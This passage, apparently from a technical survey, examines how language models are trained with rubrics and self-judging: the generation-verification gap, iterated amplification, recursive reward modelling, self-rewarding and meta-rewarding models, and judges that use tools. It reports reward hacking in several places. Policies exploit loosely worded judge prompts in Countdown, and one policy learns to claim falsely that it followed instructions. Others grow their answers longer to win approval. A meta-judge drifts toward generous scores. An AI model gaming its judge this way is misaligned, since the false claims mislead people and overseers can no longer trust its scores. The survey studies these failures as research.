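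The experiments look more like the second case. Song and colleagues ran the loop on school mathematics problems, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The policy's answers also became less varied, which may mean it had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

A majority vote can take the judge's place. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as the accuracy of an answer selected from several attempts minus the accuracy of a single attempt, and selects by majority vote. If a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each, the most common answer over many attempts will be the right one. If it gives the same wrong answer half the time, that answer will win the vote. The paper found a positive gap from majority voting on three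 of its test sets.

The gap isn't reliably largest where checking is much easier than solving. Song and colleagues tested models on small Sudoku puzzles, in which a finished grid is easy to check. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its own attempts raised its accuracy to 25.8%. The version with 7 billion parameters solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Most of the smaller models couldn't check a grid well enough to benefit, even though many could improve at school mathematics. The researchers suspect that the training data contained plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku.

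On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model had a gap of even one point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, and checking adds little. However, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap in experiments with invented facts, but only during a certain stage of a model's exposure to the data. So the gap depends on the model and its stage of training as well as on the task.

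The gap also depends on the relative strength of the policy and the judge. When Song and colleagues used different models for the two roles, a larger judge widened the gap and a larger policy narrowed it, because a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to spot. A fixed judge in rubric training therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves.

Accuracy after training can be a misleading measure. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than their gap, but the extra improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format.

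### The policy with help

The gap can reopen if the policy gets help with judging. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2019) asks for a procedure that turns any policy A into a strictly better policy A⁺, usually by spending more computation and calling A many times. In his example, A can't say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, but it can say how to measure solubility and how much of each dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams of salt, 2 kilograms of sugar). Someone who asks for these facts separately can work out that sugar is about six times more soluble.

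Christiano's procedure starts with a policy that does nothing, amplifies it, uses the amplified policy to define a reward function, trains a better policy on that reward, and amplifies again. The equivalent in a judge-trained loop is for the current policy to judge answers with more time, more copies of itself or better tools than it had when answering.

Even a little extra judging can help. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 72B assess answers in three different ways. The best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7. They tested one round of selection, so the result doesn't show that extra judging can maintain the gap while the policy trains.

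Training on approval also changes what the process approaches in the long run. If X copies the composite's answers, IDA tends towards HCH, an idealised endless tree of people who answer one another's subquestions. With approval, according to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the tree also contains models, each trained to win the approval of a person below it, who consults an older model. These models might contribute ideas that no person would have had, or bad ideas that sound convincing. Such a tree is much harder to analyse, and in rubric training it may contain no people.

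### Recursive reward modelling

A proposal from DeepMind is closer to current practice than the 2018 experiments with IDA. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from the common method of training a reward model on a person's feedback and then training an agent to maximise its reward. This fails if the person can't tell good results from bad ones. In recursive reward modelling, agents that have already gone through this training help the person to evaluate the next agent:

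1. A person trains agent A₁ on a task simple enough to evaluate unaided.
2. A₁ helps the person to evaluate the work of A₂, and their joint feedback trains A₂'s reward model.
3. A₂ helps to evaluate A₃, and so on with harder tasks.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take a person too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the person can train the assistants with ordinary feedback. A list of such jobs closely resembles a rubric.

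Leike and colleagues contrast recursive reward modelling with question-answering IDA, which they call imitating expert reasoning because the model learns to follow an expert's steps. Recursive reward modelling lets the agent solve the problem by any method and breaks only the evaluation into smaller tasks.

Leike gave a smaller example on the forum LessWrong, where Vika (2018) announced the proposal in *New safety research agenda*. One agent proposes a plan x, and another proposes its largest weakness y. The person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, and judges the plan accordingly. If φ(x, y) means that plan x survives objection y, the first agent is looking for an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y. The person considers only one objection, but if the second agent is good at finding the strongest one, a plan that survives it would survive the others too.

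| | Question-answering IDA | Recursive reward modelling | Typical rubric training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets divided | The task | The evaluation | The evaluation |
| What the policy learns from | The composite's answers | A reward | A reward |
| Who sets the standard | A person, by combining subanswers | A person with trained assistants | A rubric writer and a judge model |
| Does the signal improve as the models do? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

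The first two rows show why rubric training is closer to recursive reward modelling, and the last two show what it lacks. Current rubric pipelines rarely train the judge's assistants on human feedback or use one round's policy to help judge the next.

Both methods depend on a complete list of things to evaluate. Leike and colleagues warn that if the person forgets some aspect of the result, the new agent may change that aspect in any direction. They suggest training one agent to propose how to divide the evaluation and another to point out what is missing. They also leave open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the agent it helps train.

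The approach assumes that evaluating is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as giving it. They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the agent also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

### What counts as amplification

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification. In the discussion below Vika's post, Wei Dai asked whether, in that case, it was anything new. Leike replied that he had understood amplification to mean something quite different. He said the term now seemed to cover debate, AlphaGo and much else, and it wasn't obvious to him what didn't count.

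Christiano described iterated amplification as a very general framework in which an amplification procedure makes an agent more capable and a distillation procedure uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. The output of each procedure becomes the input of the other. He named AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration as training methods with this form, but didn't think debate obviously fit. He also said the human "isn't really an essential part". He wanted a tool for analysis that splits the problem of training a safe system into two problems that look easier.

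Later uses of the term are at least as broad. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, counts longer thinking, parallel copies and the selection of the best answers as amplification, and reinforcement learning as distillation. In the story, the method spreads from mathematics and code to subjective work once models become good enough at judging quality. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also applies the term to using more computation on answers during training, and Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) uses it to describe the training of a commercial model family.

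On this reading, rubric training is iterated amplification, but so are *STaR* and DeepSeek's training with a checker. Even a loop with a much stronger outside judge qualifies, because the policy and judge together do better than the policy alone. Calling a loop iterated amplification therefore doesn't establish whether it can do without ground truth. Christiano's framework is still useful for thinking about safety. He hoped that both steps would preserve alignment, provided the amplified expert is smart enough relative to the agent it trains. A fixed judge may meet that condition early in training and stop meeting it as the policy improves.

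A narrower reading follows the 2018 paper, which replaces an external objective with a person's way of splitting questions and combining answers. OpenAI made the same distinction when it announced the work, saying that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. By this standard, almost no rubric training qualifies as iterated amplification. Physicians who write rubrics supply human judgment, but the policy doesn't help them form it, and nobody breaks a difficult criterion into easier questions.

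This reading is stricter than the paper it is based on. Christiano and colleagues present delegating subquestions as one design choice within a larger framework, and they expect that a sufficiently capable X could eventually help choose the subquestions too.

For the question of ground truth, the most useful requirement is that each round's model help build the next round's training signal, which falls between the two readings. Rubric training with a fixed outside judge doesn't meet this requirement, whoever wrote the rubric. A policy that judges its own answers meets it, but only until its generation-verification gap closes. If the policy has help that makes it better at judging answers than at writing them, and that advantage returns after each update, then rubric training is iterated amplification in a sense that distinguishes it from learning from a teacher.

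## What happens when a model judges its own answers?

If the policy is also the judge, each training update changes both the answers and the standard applied to them. The judge may improve along with the policy, so that each round produces a better training signal for the next. But it may also keep its blind spots or acquire new ones, and the scores alone wouldn't show which had happened.

### Self-rewarding language models

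Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B and two sets of examples based on human work. One contained 3,200 instructions with answers that people had written. The other contained 1,630 examples of judging. To make these, a model scored answers that people had already ranked, and the researchers kept only the evaluations that agreed with the human ranking. Fine-tuning on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later round had four steps:

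1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores every answer out of 5 using a general rubric that covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scores each answer three times, and the system takes the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. The policy trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without needing a separate reward model.

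Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on human examples, so the policy trained on its own judgments only twice:

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
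| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare two models' answers to 805 everyday requests. The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and judge models tend to favour long answers. In a small blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models by growing margins, so GPT-4's biases don't fully explain the improvement.

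The judge improved too, even though it received no new judging examples after the start. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions in general, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge. But the human data helped much more. The judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added another 3 points.

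Scores on the two tests with known answers fell slightly. Yuan and colleagues consider the tested abilities roughly preserved and note that the training prompts contained little reasoning. They conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

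### A judge for the judge

Self-rewarding training improves the judge only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train the judge directly by giving the model a third role, the meta-judge. In this role, the model compares two of its own evaluations of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The preferred and rejected evaluations then form a DPO training pair, as preferred and rejected answers do.

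The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first fine-tuned on the earlier judging examples. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and evaluated every answer 11 times. To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the preferred one. They ran self-rewarding training with the same length control for comparison. The results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

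| Stage | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Self-rewarding training nearly levelled off in the fourth round. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, its score fell from 28.2% to 27.3%, while meta-rewarding training reached 29.1%. Both differences are within the margin of error.

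The meta-rewarding policy was still improving in round four, but the researchers had trained the judge only in the first two rounds. After one round of training, the meta-judge strongly preferred generous evaluations. When two evaluations gave different scores, it chose the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When the scores were equal, it chose whichever evaluation came first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge learned from these choices, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones.

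It is also unclear how much the judge improved. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 about answers from the original model. After four rounds of either method, when the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with that order about 64.5% of the time. On pairs that GPT-4 had labelled in advance, the meta-rewarding judge agreed 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the self-rewarding judge and 56.0% for the original model. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last. These small differences don't show that better judging caused the final jump in win rate.

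### What a self-judge can add without outside data

Both methods first trained the model on judging examples based on human rankings. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran them without this stage on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 52.4% before training. Self-rewarding training lowered it to 51.3%, and meta-rewarding training raised it to only 54.7%. This suggests that the human examples produced much of the improvement in the original experiments, although Qwen3-8B was also a stronger model with less room to improve.

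Ou and colleagues' method reached 59.9% after a few dozen training steps. The policy writes four answers and compares every pair several times, and each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, adjusted for length. The judge's reward depends on whether each verdict agrees with the ranking from all the verdicts combined. This rewards the judge for being consistent, even if it always prefers answers with the same flaw. Majority-vote self-training has the same weakness.

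*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the judge knows nothing beyond what the policy's own probabilities contain. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is its log-probability under the current policy π_t:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

DPO then shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. If the update is exact and DPO's β, the parameter that limits how far the policy moves, equals 1, each answer's new probability is proportional to the square of its old one. Suppose a policy gives three different answers to a question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%:

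| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| C | 20% | 11% | 2% |

If A is correct, the policy appears to teach itself, but if B is correct, the same procedure lowers its accuracy from 30% to 11%. A judge that reads and reasons about an answer can do better, because checking may reveal something the policy's probabilities don't reflect. How well self-judging works therefore depends on whether the model checks an answer or only scores it by how familiar it looks.

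### Self-judging in DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2

Large developers now use self-judging in their main training pipelines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy to judge its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify. This generative judge reasons in writing and replaces the usual reward model, which outputs a single number and needs extensive human annotation to train. The training data includes rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging and answering together.

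DeepSeek's researchers say that this brings the model's reasoning ability into its evaluations and results in "highly robust scoring". They also say the judge needs only a "minimal set" of varied human annotations. Their description of the method omits the number of annotations, what the annotators labelled, and the judge's error rate. It also doesn't compare the judge with a separate reward model.

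In DeepSeek's comparisons of Chinese creative writing, V4-Pro's writing beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's for quality 77.5% of the time, though it lost narrowly to Claude Opus 4.5's on the hardest prompts. But a good result in writing can't be credited to the self-judge alone, because DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into V4-Pro.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, takes a similar approach but still relies partly on ground truth. The model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report, giving feedback based on rubrics, according to Kimi's release post. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the critic on a mix of open-source and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the critic compares pairs of the policy's answers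 using several sets of rubrics, some of which people wrote or annotated. Moonshot also keeps refining the critic on problems where a checker can supply the right verdict.

This design should stop the critic from drifting on checkable tasks. It would also help with open-ended tasks if skill at judging carries over, but a critic that gets better at spotting faulty code won't necessarily get better at spotting a weak argument. The case for K2's critic depends on this expected transfer, which is a reason to try the design but doesn't show how accurately the critic judges research reports.

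Some systems that appear to judge themselves rely on a separate judge to set the standard. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a policy and training a critic, so that the critic's advice keeps up with the policy's weaknesses. A separate judge model decides whether each piece of advice was useful, and the critic is rewarded accordingly. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7.

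### Where self-judging matched a checker

Researchers can test a self-judge properly on tasks with known answers, because they can hide the checker from the policy and use it only for measurement. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen 2.5 7B. A frozen copy of the model judged each answer correct or incorrect without seeing a reference solution, and GRPO trained the policy on those verdicts. The judge saw only the final answer, so a persuasive explanation couldn't influence its verdict.

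The first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. Training with the self-judge improved performance by about 20% over the starting model, the same as training with a formal checker.

This success depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts, and the policy learned to exploit all but the most explicit one. With every prompt, the judge rejected most wrong answers early in training, but with the other three it later began to accept them, and the policy's reward rose without a matching rise in correct solutions. The researchers knew this because a formal checker was scoring the same answers in the background, and on a task without a checker, all four runs might have looked successful.

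The second task was integration, a calculus problem whose answer can be checked by differentiating it. On a set of simple problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, yet the policy improved. Some of the apparent improvement came from learning the output format, since the model's real starting accuracy was 54%, well above its initial score.

Simonds and colleagues then also had the model write its own practice problems, 9,000 variants of problems from the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. After training on its own verdicts, the model scored 43% on the exam, which the paper reports as an 8% improvement, and then stopped improving. GPT-4o scored 42%, which is practically equal on an exam with only 20 questions. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge caused the plateau, but they didn't test a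 judge that improves with the policy.

In another run, GPT-4o judged a different 7-billion-parameter model that was better than GPT-4o at these integration problems, and that model's score rose from 50% to 67%. So, at least for integration, a judge doesn't have to be better at solving the problems than the model it judges.

### A useful detector that failed as a reward

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found the opposite with agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Their work concerns rules that an agent should follow whether or not it completes its task, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. They compared a program that detects each violation with a critic that is the same model as the policy. Both imposed the same penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in customer-service tasks, with three training runs each:

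| Source of the penalty | Correct flags | Violations caught | Violations per episode after training | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 100% | 100% | 0.38 | 33% |
| Self-critic that changes with the policy | 94% | 100% | 0.94 | 0% |
| Frozen self-critic | 94% | 100% | 0.93 | 0% |

The critic caught every violation, and only 6% of its flags were false alarms, but the policy learned almost nothing from it. The frozen critic did equally badly, so the critic's changes during training didn't cause the failure. Li and Shi attribute the failure to what they call a false-positive rate of about 6%.

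False alarms could do this much damage because the policy almost never completed the task. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, their rewards can differ only through penalties. If each attempt also breaks the same rule once, the program penalises them equally and the policy learns nothing from that group. But if the self-critic raises a false alarm on one attempt, GRPO turns that mistake into a large update in a meaningless direction.

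This explanation is plausible but untested. Li and Shi didn't vary the error rate, for example by adding the same share of false alarms to the program's verdicts. The program's advantage is also less certain than the averages make it look, because its 33% success rate had a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give.

In a second experiment, Li and Shi used simulated airline customer service, where success depends on making the change that the customer wants. The self-critic was useful for detecting failures in which the agent had broken no explicit rule. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct flags with the share of failures caught, was 0.63, compared with 0.23 for a set of programmed rules. But when Li and Shi used the critic's verdicts as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy, the policy's success fell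 from 0.01 to 0.00 over 20 training steps. Training on the true outcome raised success from 0.09 to 0.50.

The critic could also rarely tell whether an agent had read a file before overwriting it, even when given the rule, and larger critics were no better.

### Why the type of task may matter

Error rates alone can't explain why self-judging worked in one set of experiments and failed in the other. The integration judge had a higher error rate than the 6% that Li and Shi blame for their failure, yet the policy still learned. The two rates also measure different things, since the integration rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted and the 6% is the share of the critic's accusations that were false.

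One relevant difference is how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, as in the integration experiment:

| Policy's accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 54% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

Nearly all the answers the judge accepts are right at the integration model's starting accuracy, but most would be wrong at the success rates in the agent experiments. If the judge's mistakes are random, right answers still get a higher reward on average, but detecting the difference would take many more attempts.

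The tasks also differ in what the judge can check. To verify a Countdown solution, the judge only has to redo the arithmetic. In the airline task, the critic has to work out what the customer wanted, which is the same problem the agent failed to solve. Rereading the conversation gives the critic no new information, so the generation-verification gap is probably small. A program can easily track which files an agent has read, but the critic evidently couldn't do it reliably.

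On this account, self-judging should work best when the policy already succeeds fairly often and the judge can verify an answer with a short, separate procedure. Much open-ended work doesn't meet the second condition. For example, a judge can't check a research plan by recomputing it, as it can with a sum, although it may still detect that the plan omits a budget.

Model size could also explain the difference in results. Simonds and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, while the self-critics that failed as rewards had 1.7 and 4 billion. The successful judge assessed short final answers, and the critics assessed long sequences of actions. No one has yet tested the same model on both sets of tasks, which would separate the effects of task type and model size.

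## Can extra computation, tools or context make the judge better than the model it trains?

A policy that judges its own answers eventually stops improving unless the judge gets help that the policy doesn't have when it answers. That help can be extra computation, such as writing more answers or checking each one many times, which a model can do on any new problem. It can also be information from outside the model, such as an expert's label, the files in a code repository, or a rubric written by a stronger model. Running a program is somewhere between the two, because it takes only computation but provides information that the model didn't produce.

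### Combining parallel answers into a reference

Rubrics written with a reference answer train better policies than rubrics written without one, but the reference usually comes from an expert. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, replaced the expert's answer with one that the model puts together from its own attempts:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the initial model reads all eight and writes one combined answer, the estimated reference. It doesn't see the prompt, so that it won't simply answer the question again.
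3. The frozen copy turns the estimated reference into a rubric of at least five yes-or-no criteria.
4. GPT-4o checks the policy's eight answers against each criterion. An answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets.
5. GRPO updates the policy, which then answers the next prompts.

The second step is closer to IDA than choosing the best of several answers is, because the combined answer can be better than all of them. On about 1% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of competition problems with known answers, the combined answer was right even though all eight attempts were wrong. With Qwen 3 4B, combining eight attempts gave an accuracy of 85%, compared with 81% for a majority vote. With only one attempt to work from, the model's accuracy was 80%, one point higher than the attempt itself, so most of the benefit came from comparing attempts.

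For medical advice, they trained three small models on HealthBench prompts and tested them on 500 other conversations, using the physicians' rubrics:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one answer | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| No training, eight answers combined | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Training on self-written rubrics | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Training on physicians' rubrics | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
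| Training on a judge's comparison with the estimated reference | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the estimated references | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so the self-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' for two of the models and better for Gemma. The trained policies also matched or beat the combined answers they had learned from, while writing one answer instead of nine.

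The plain judge was a weak baseline because it had to decide, as strictly as possible, whether an answer was equivalent to the estimated reference, and two good pieces of medical advice are rarely equivalent. If all eight answers fail, they give GRPO no training signal.

Training the model to copy the estimated references worked less well than training it with a reward based on them, which favours the reinforcement learning version of IDA over the version tested in 2018.

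The loop uses no human answers, but it relies on GPT-4o, which is much stronger than any of the three policies and graded both the training answers and the test. Jayalath and colleagues also tried weaker judges with the Llama policy, scoring the results with a different grader. The policy reached 0.48 with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and 0.54 with Llama 3.3 70B. Without a starting score from that grader, it is unclear how much the policy gained when its judge was no stronger than itself.

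Rubrics that the Llama model wrote from the question alone raised its score from 0.29 to 0.34, and rubrics based on the reference estimated from the eight answers raised it to 0.38. So a little under half of the gain came from combining answers, and the rest needed only a self-written rubric and GPT-4o's verdicts.

Training was one continuous run of up to 1,000 updates. The rubric writer was a frozen copy of the policy, but the answers it worked from improved as the policy trained. Progress stopped once the policy's answers to a prompt became alike, because the frozen copy then had no disagreements to resolve. By that point, combining eight of the trained policy's answers was hardly better than using one. The generation-verification gap had closed, as it did in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

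### A judge for proofs and a check on its criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) went further by retraining the judge as the policy improved. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, which a formal proof checker can't read. The rubric gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error.

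Experts provided the initial standard. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A judge then learned by reinforcement learning to predict the experts' scores, with a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the judge's score and s is the expert's. This reward has a loophole, because a judge can give a flawed proof the right low score for an invented reason. To close it, experts also rated the judge's written criticisms, and a second judge, the "meta-verifier", learned to predict those ratings. It decides whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score.

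The researchers then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the second judge, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. Because the same judge supplied both the training signal and the quality figures, some of the rise may reflect criticisms that it rates more highly but that are no better. The setup resembles Leike's example of a person who decides whether an objection to a plan is real, except that a model trained on experts' ratings replaces the person.

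The policy learns both to prove theorems and to assess its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found faults. Its reward, provided the answer has the right format, is

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z

where R_Y is the judge's score for the proof, and R_Z measures how accurate and well justified the policy's own assessment is. A policy that fails to prove a theorem but explains the failure correctly can earn 0.24. If it calls the failed proof perfect, it earns nothing.

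As the policy improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, so the judge needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues used extra computation to label them:

1. The judge writes n independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system generates m assessments of whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the label.
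4. If no analysis finds a valid fault, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

A calculation shows why both kinds of checking are necessary. Suppose one analysis has a 30% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof. Eight independent analyses then have a 94% chance of finding it. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of inventing a fault in a correct proof, the eight together will wrongly flag 34% of correct proofs. If the second check dismisses nine out of ten invented faults, that figure falls to about 4%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. If the judge never recognises an error, more analyses won't find it, and the system will label the proof correct.

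Each iteration began by training the judge. The policy then started from the judge's weights, and the next judge started from a model that combined both skills, so the two roles improved together. In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

For the hardest competition problems, the final model also used a large amount of computation on each problem. It wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in all. It then revised the 64 best proofs in response to criticisms, and repeated the process until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had gone by. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs:

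| Competition | Problems solved completely | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 118 out of 120 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. Because experts did the grading, these results are much stronger evidence than scores from the system's own judge. But they measure the whole system, so they don't show how much of its ability came from the two iterations without human labels.

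### Judging the same answer many times

Extra judging also helps outside mathematics, though by less. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own principles for each prompt, criticises the answers by those principles, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. During training it received a reward of 1 when its scores agreed with a labelled preference and −1 when they didn't. To use more computation, the researchers ran it several times on the same answers and added up each answer's scores.

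The judge's average score on a group of judging benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one judgment to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Some of this gain only cancels out the randomness of sampling, since a single judgment made without random sampling scored 69.9. The average rose to 72.8 when a second model, trained to recognise bad judgments, discarded the half of the 32 judgments that it rated lowest. On one of the benchmarks, a plain vote over 32 judgments did about as well as a judge with 671 billion parameters.

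An early experiment by Liu and colleagues separates the effect of extra computation from that of extra information. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1% of the time, and about as often (75.9%) when it first wrote its own principles. When the researchers used the known labels to keep only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The weaker Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles, and to 68.0% when they were filtered. On a second set, about following instructions, neither model improved until the labels were used to filter its principles.

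Liu and colleagues left policy training with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, so these results measure only how well it judges a fixed set of answers.

Adding up scores may also be the wrong way to combine judgments when the task is to find errors. If only 30% of readings catch a mistake, a majority vote will usually miss it. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead rejected a proof if any check found an error. Adding more checks steadily improved this method but had almost no effect on majority voting.

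The most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. This is one of the few cases where a judge divides its work into smaller questions, as H does in IDA. With GPT-5-mini and up to seven checks, it caught about 84% of flawed proofs, up from about 68% with a single check. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

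Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders had marked correct. Ten of the proofs had critical errors that the graders had missed. Four of the objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. So repeated checking by a weak judge produces more false alarms as well as finding more real errors.

### Running code and reading the repository

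A judge that can only read may repeat the same mistake no matter how often it tries. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for advice on choosing a college and requires the letter p at least 15 times. One response contains 16 and the other 13. A judge without tools preferred the response with 13 in all six trials, regardless of which response came first. A judge that could run Python counted the letters and chose correctly every time.

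Liu and Wang trained this second judge, which has four billion parameters, to imitate judgments by the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They kept only the judgments that agreed with existing preference labels. The larger model and the labels both provide outside information, but the trained judge can also gain from extra computation. Averaging five judgments per answer raised its accuracy from 68.1% to 73.5%, compared with 71.7% for the larger model using one judgment per answer.

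They then used the frozen judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The policy's average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 53.9 to 56.6. With a judge that only read the answers, the score instead fell to 51.8, partly because the policy had learned to end its answers by claiming that it had followed the instructions. Such a claim doesn't affect a word count computed by a program. But the two judges also differed in their training and in how they scored answers, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

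Further training improved a rubric writer's score on judging benchmarks but made some of its rubrics worse. Liu and Wang rewarded the writer whenever its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer, and the judge's accuracy rose by a point. On instruction-following prompts, however, agreement with experts' rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on a scale of 100. The writer had replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy.

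A tool-using judge can also improve over several rounds without a teacher, provided it has labels in every round. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, applied *STaR* to judging, using about 26,000 comparisons with known preferences. They trained a judge by reinforcement learning, had it write several judgments for each comparison, and kept one that reached the right verdict with working code. They then trained the initial model on these judgments and repeated the cycle. The resulting judge matched a version that had first learned from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

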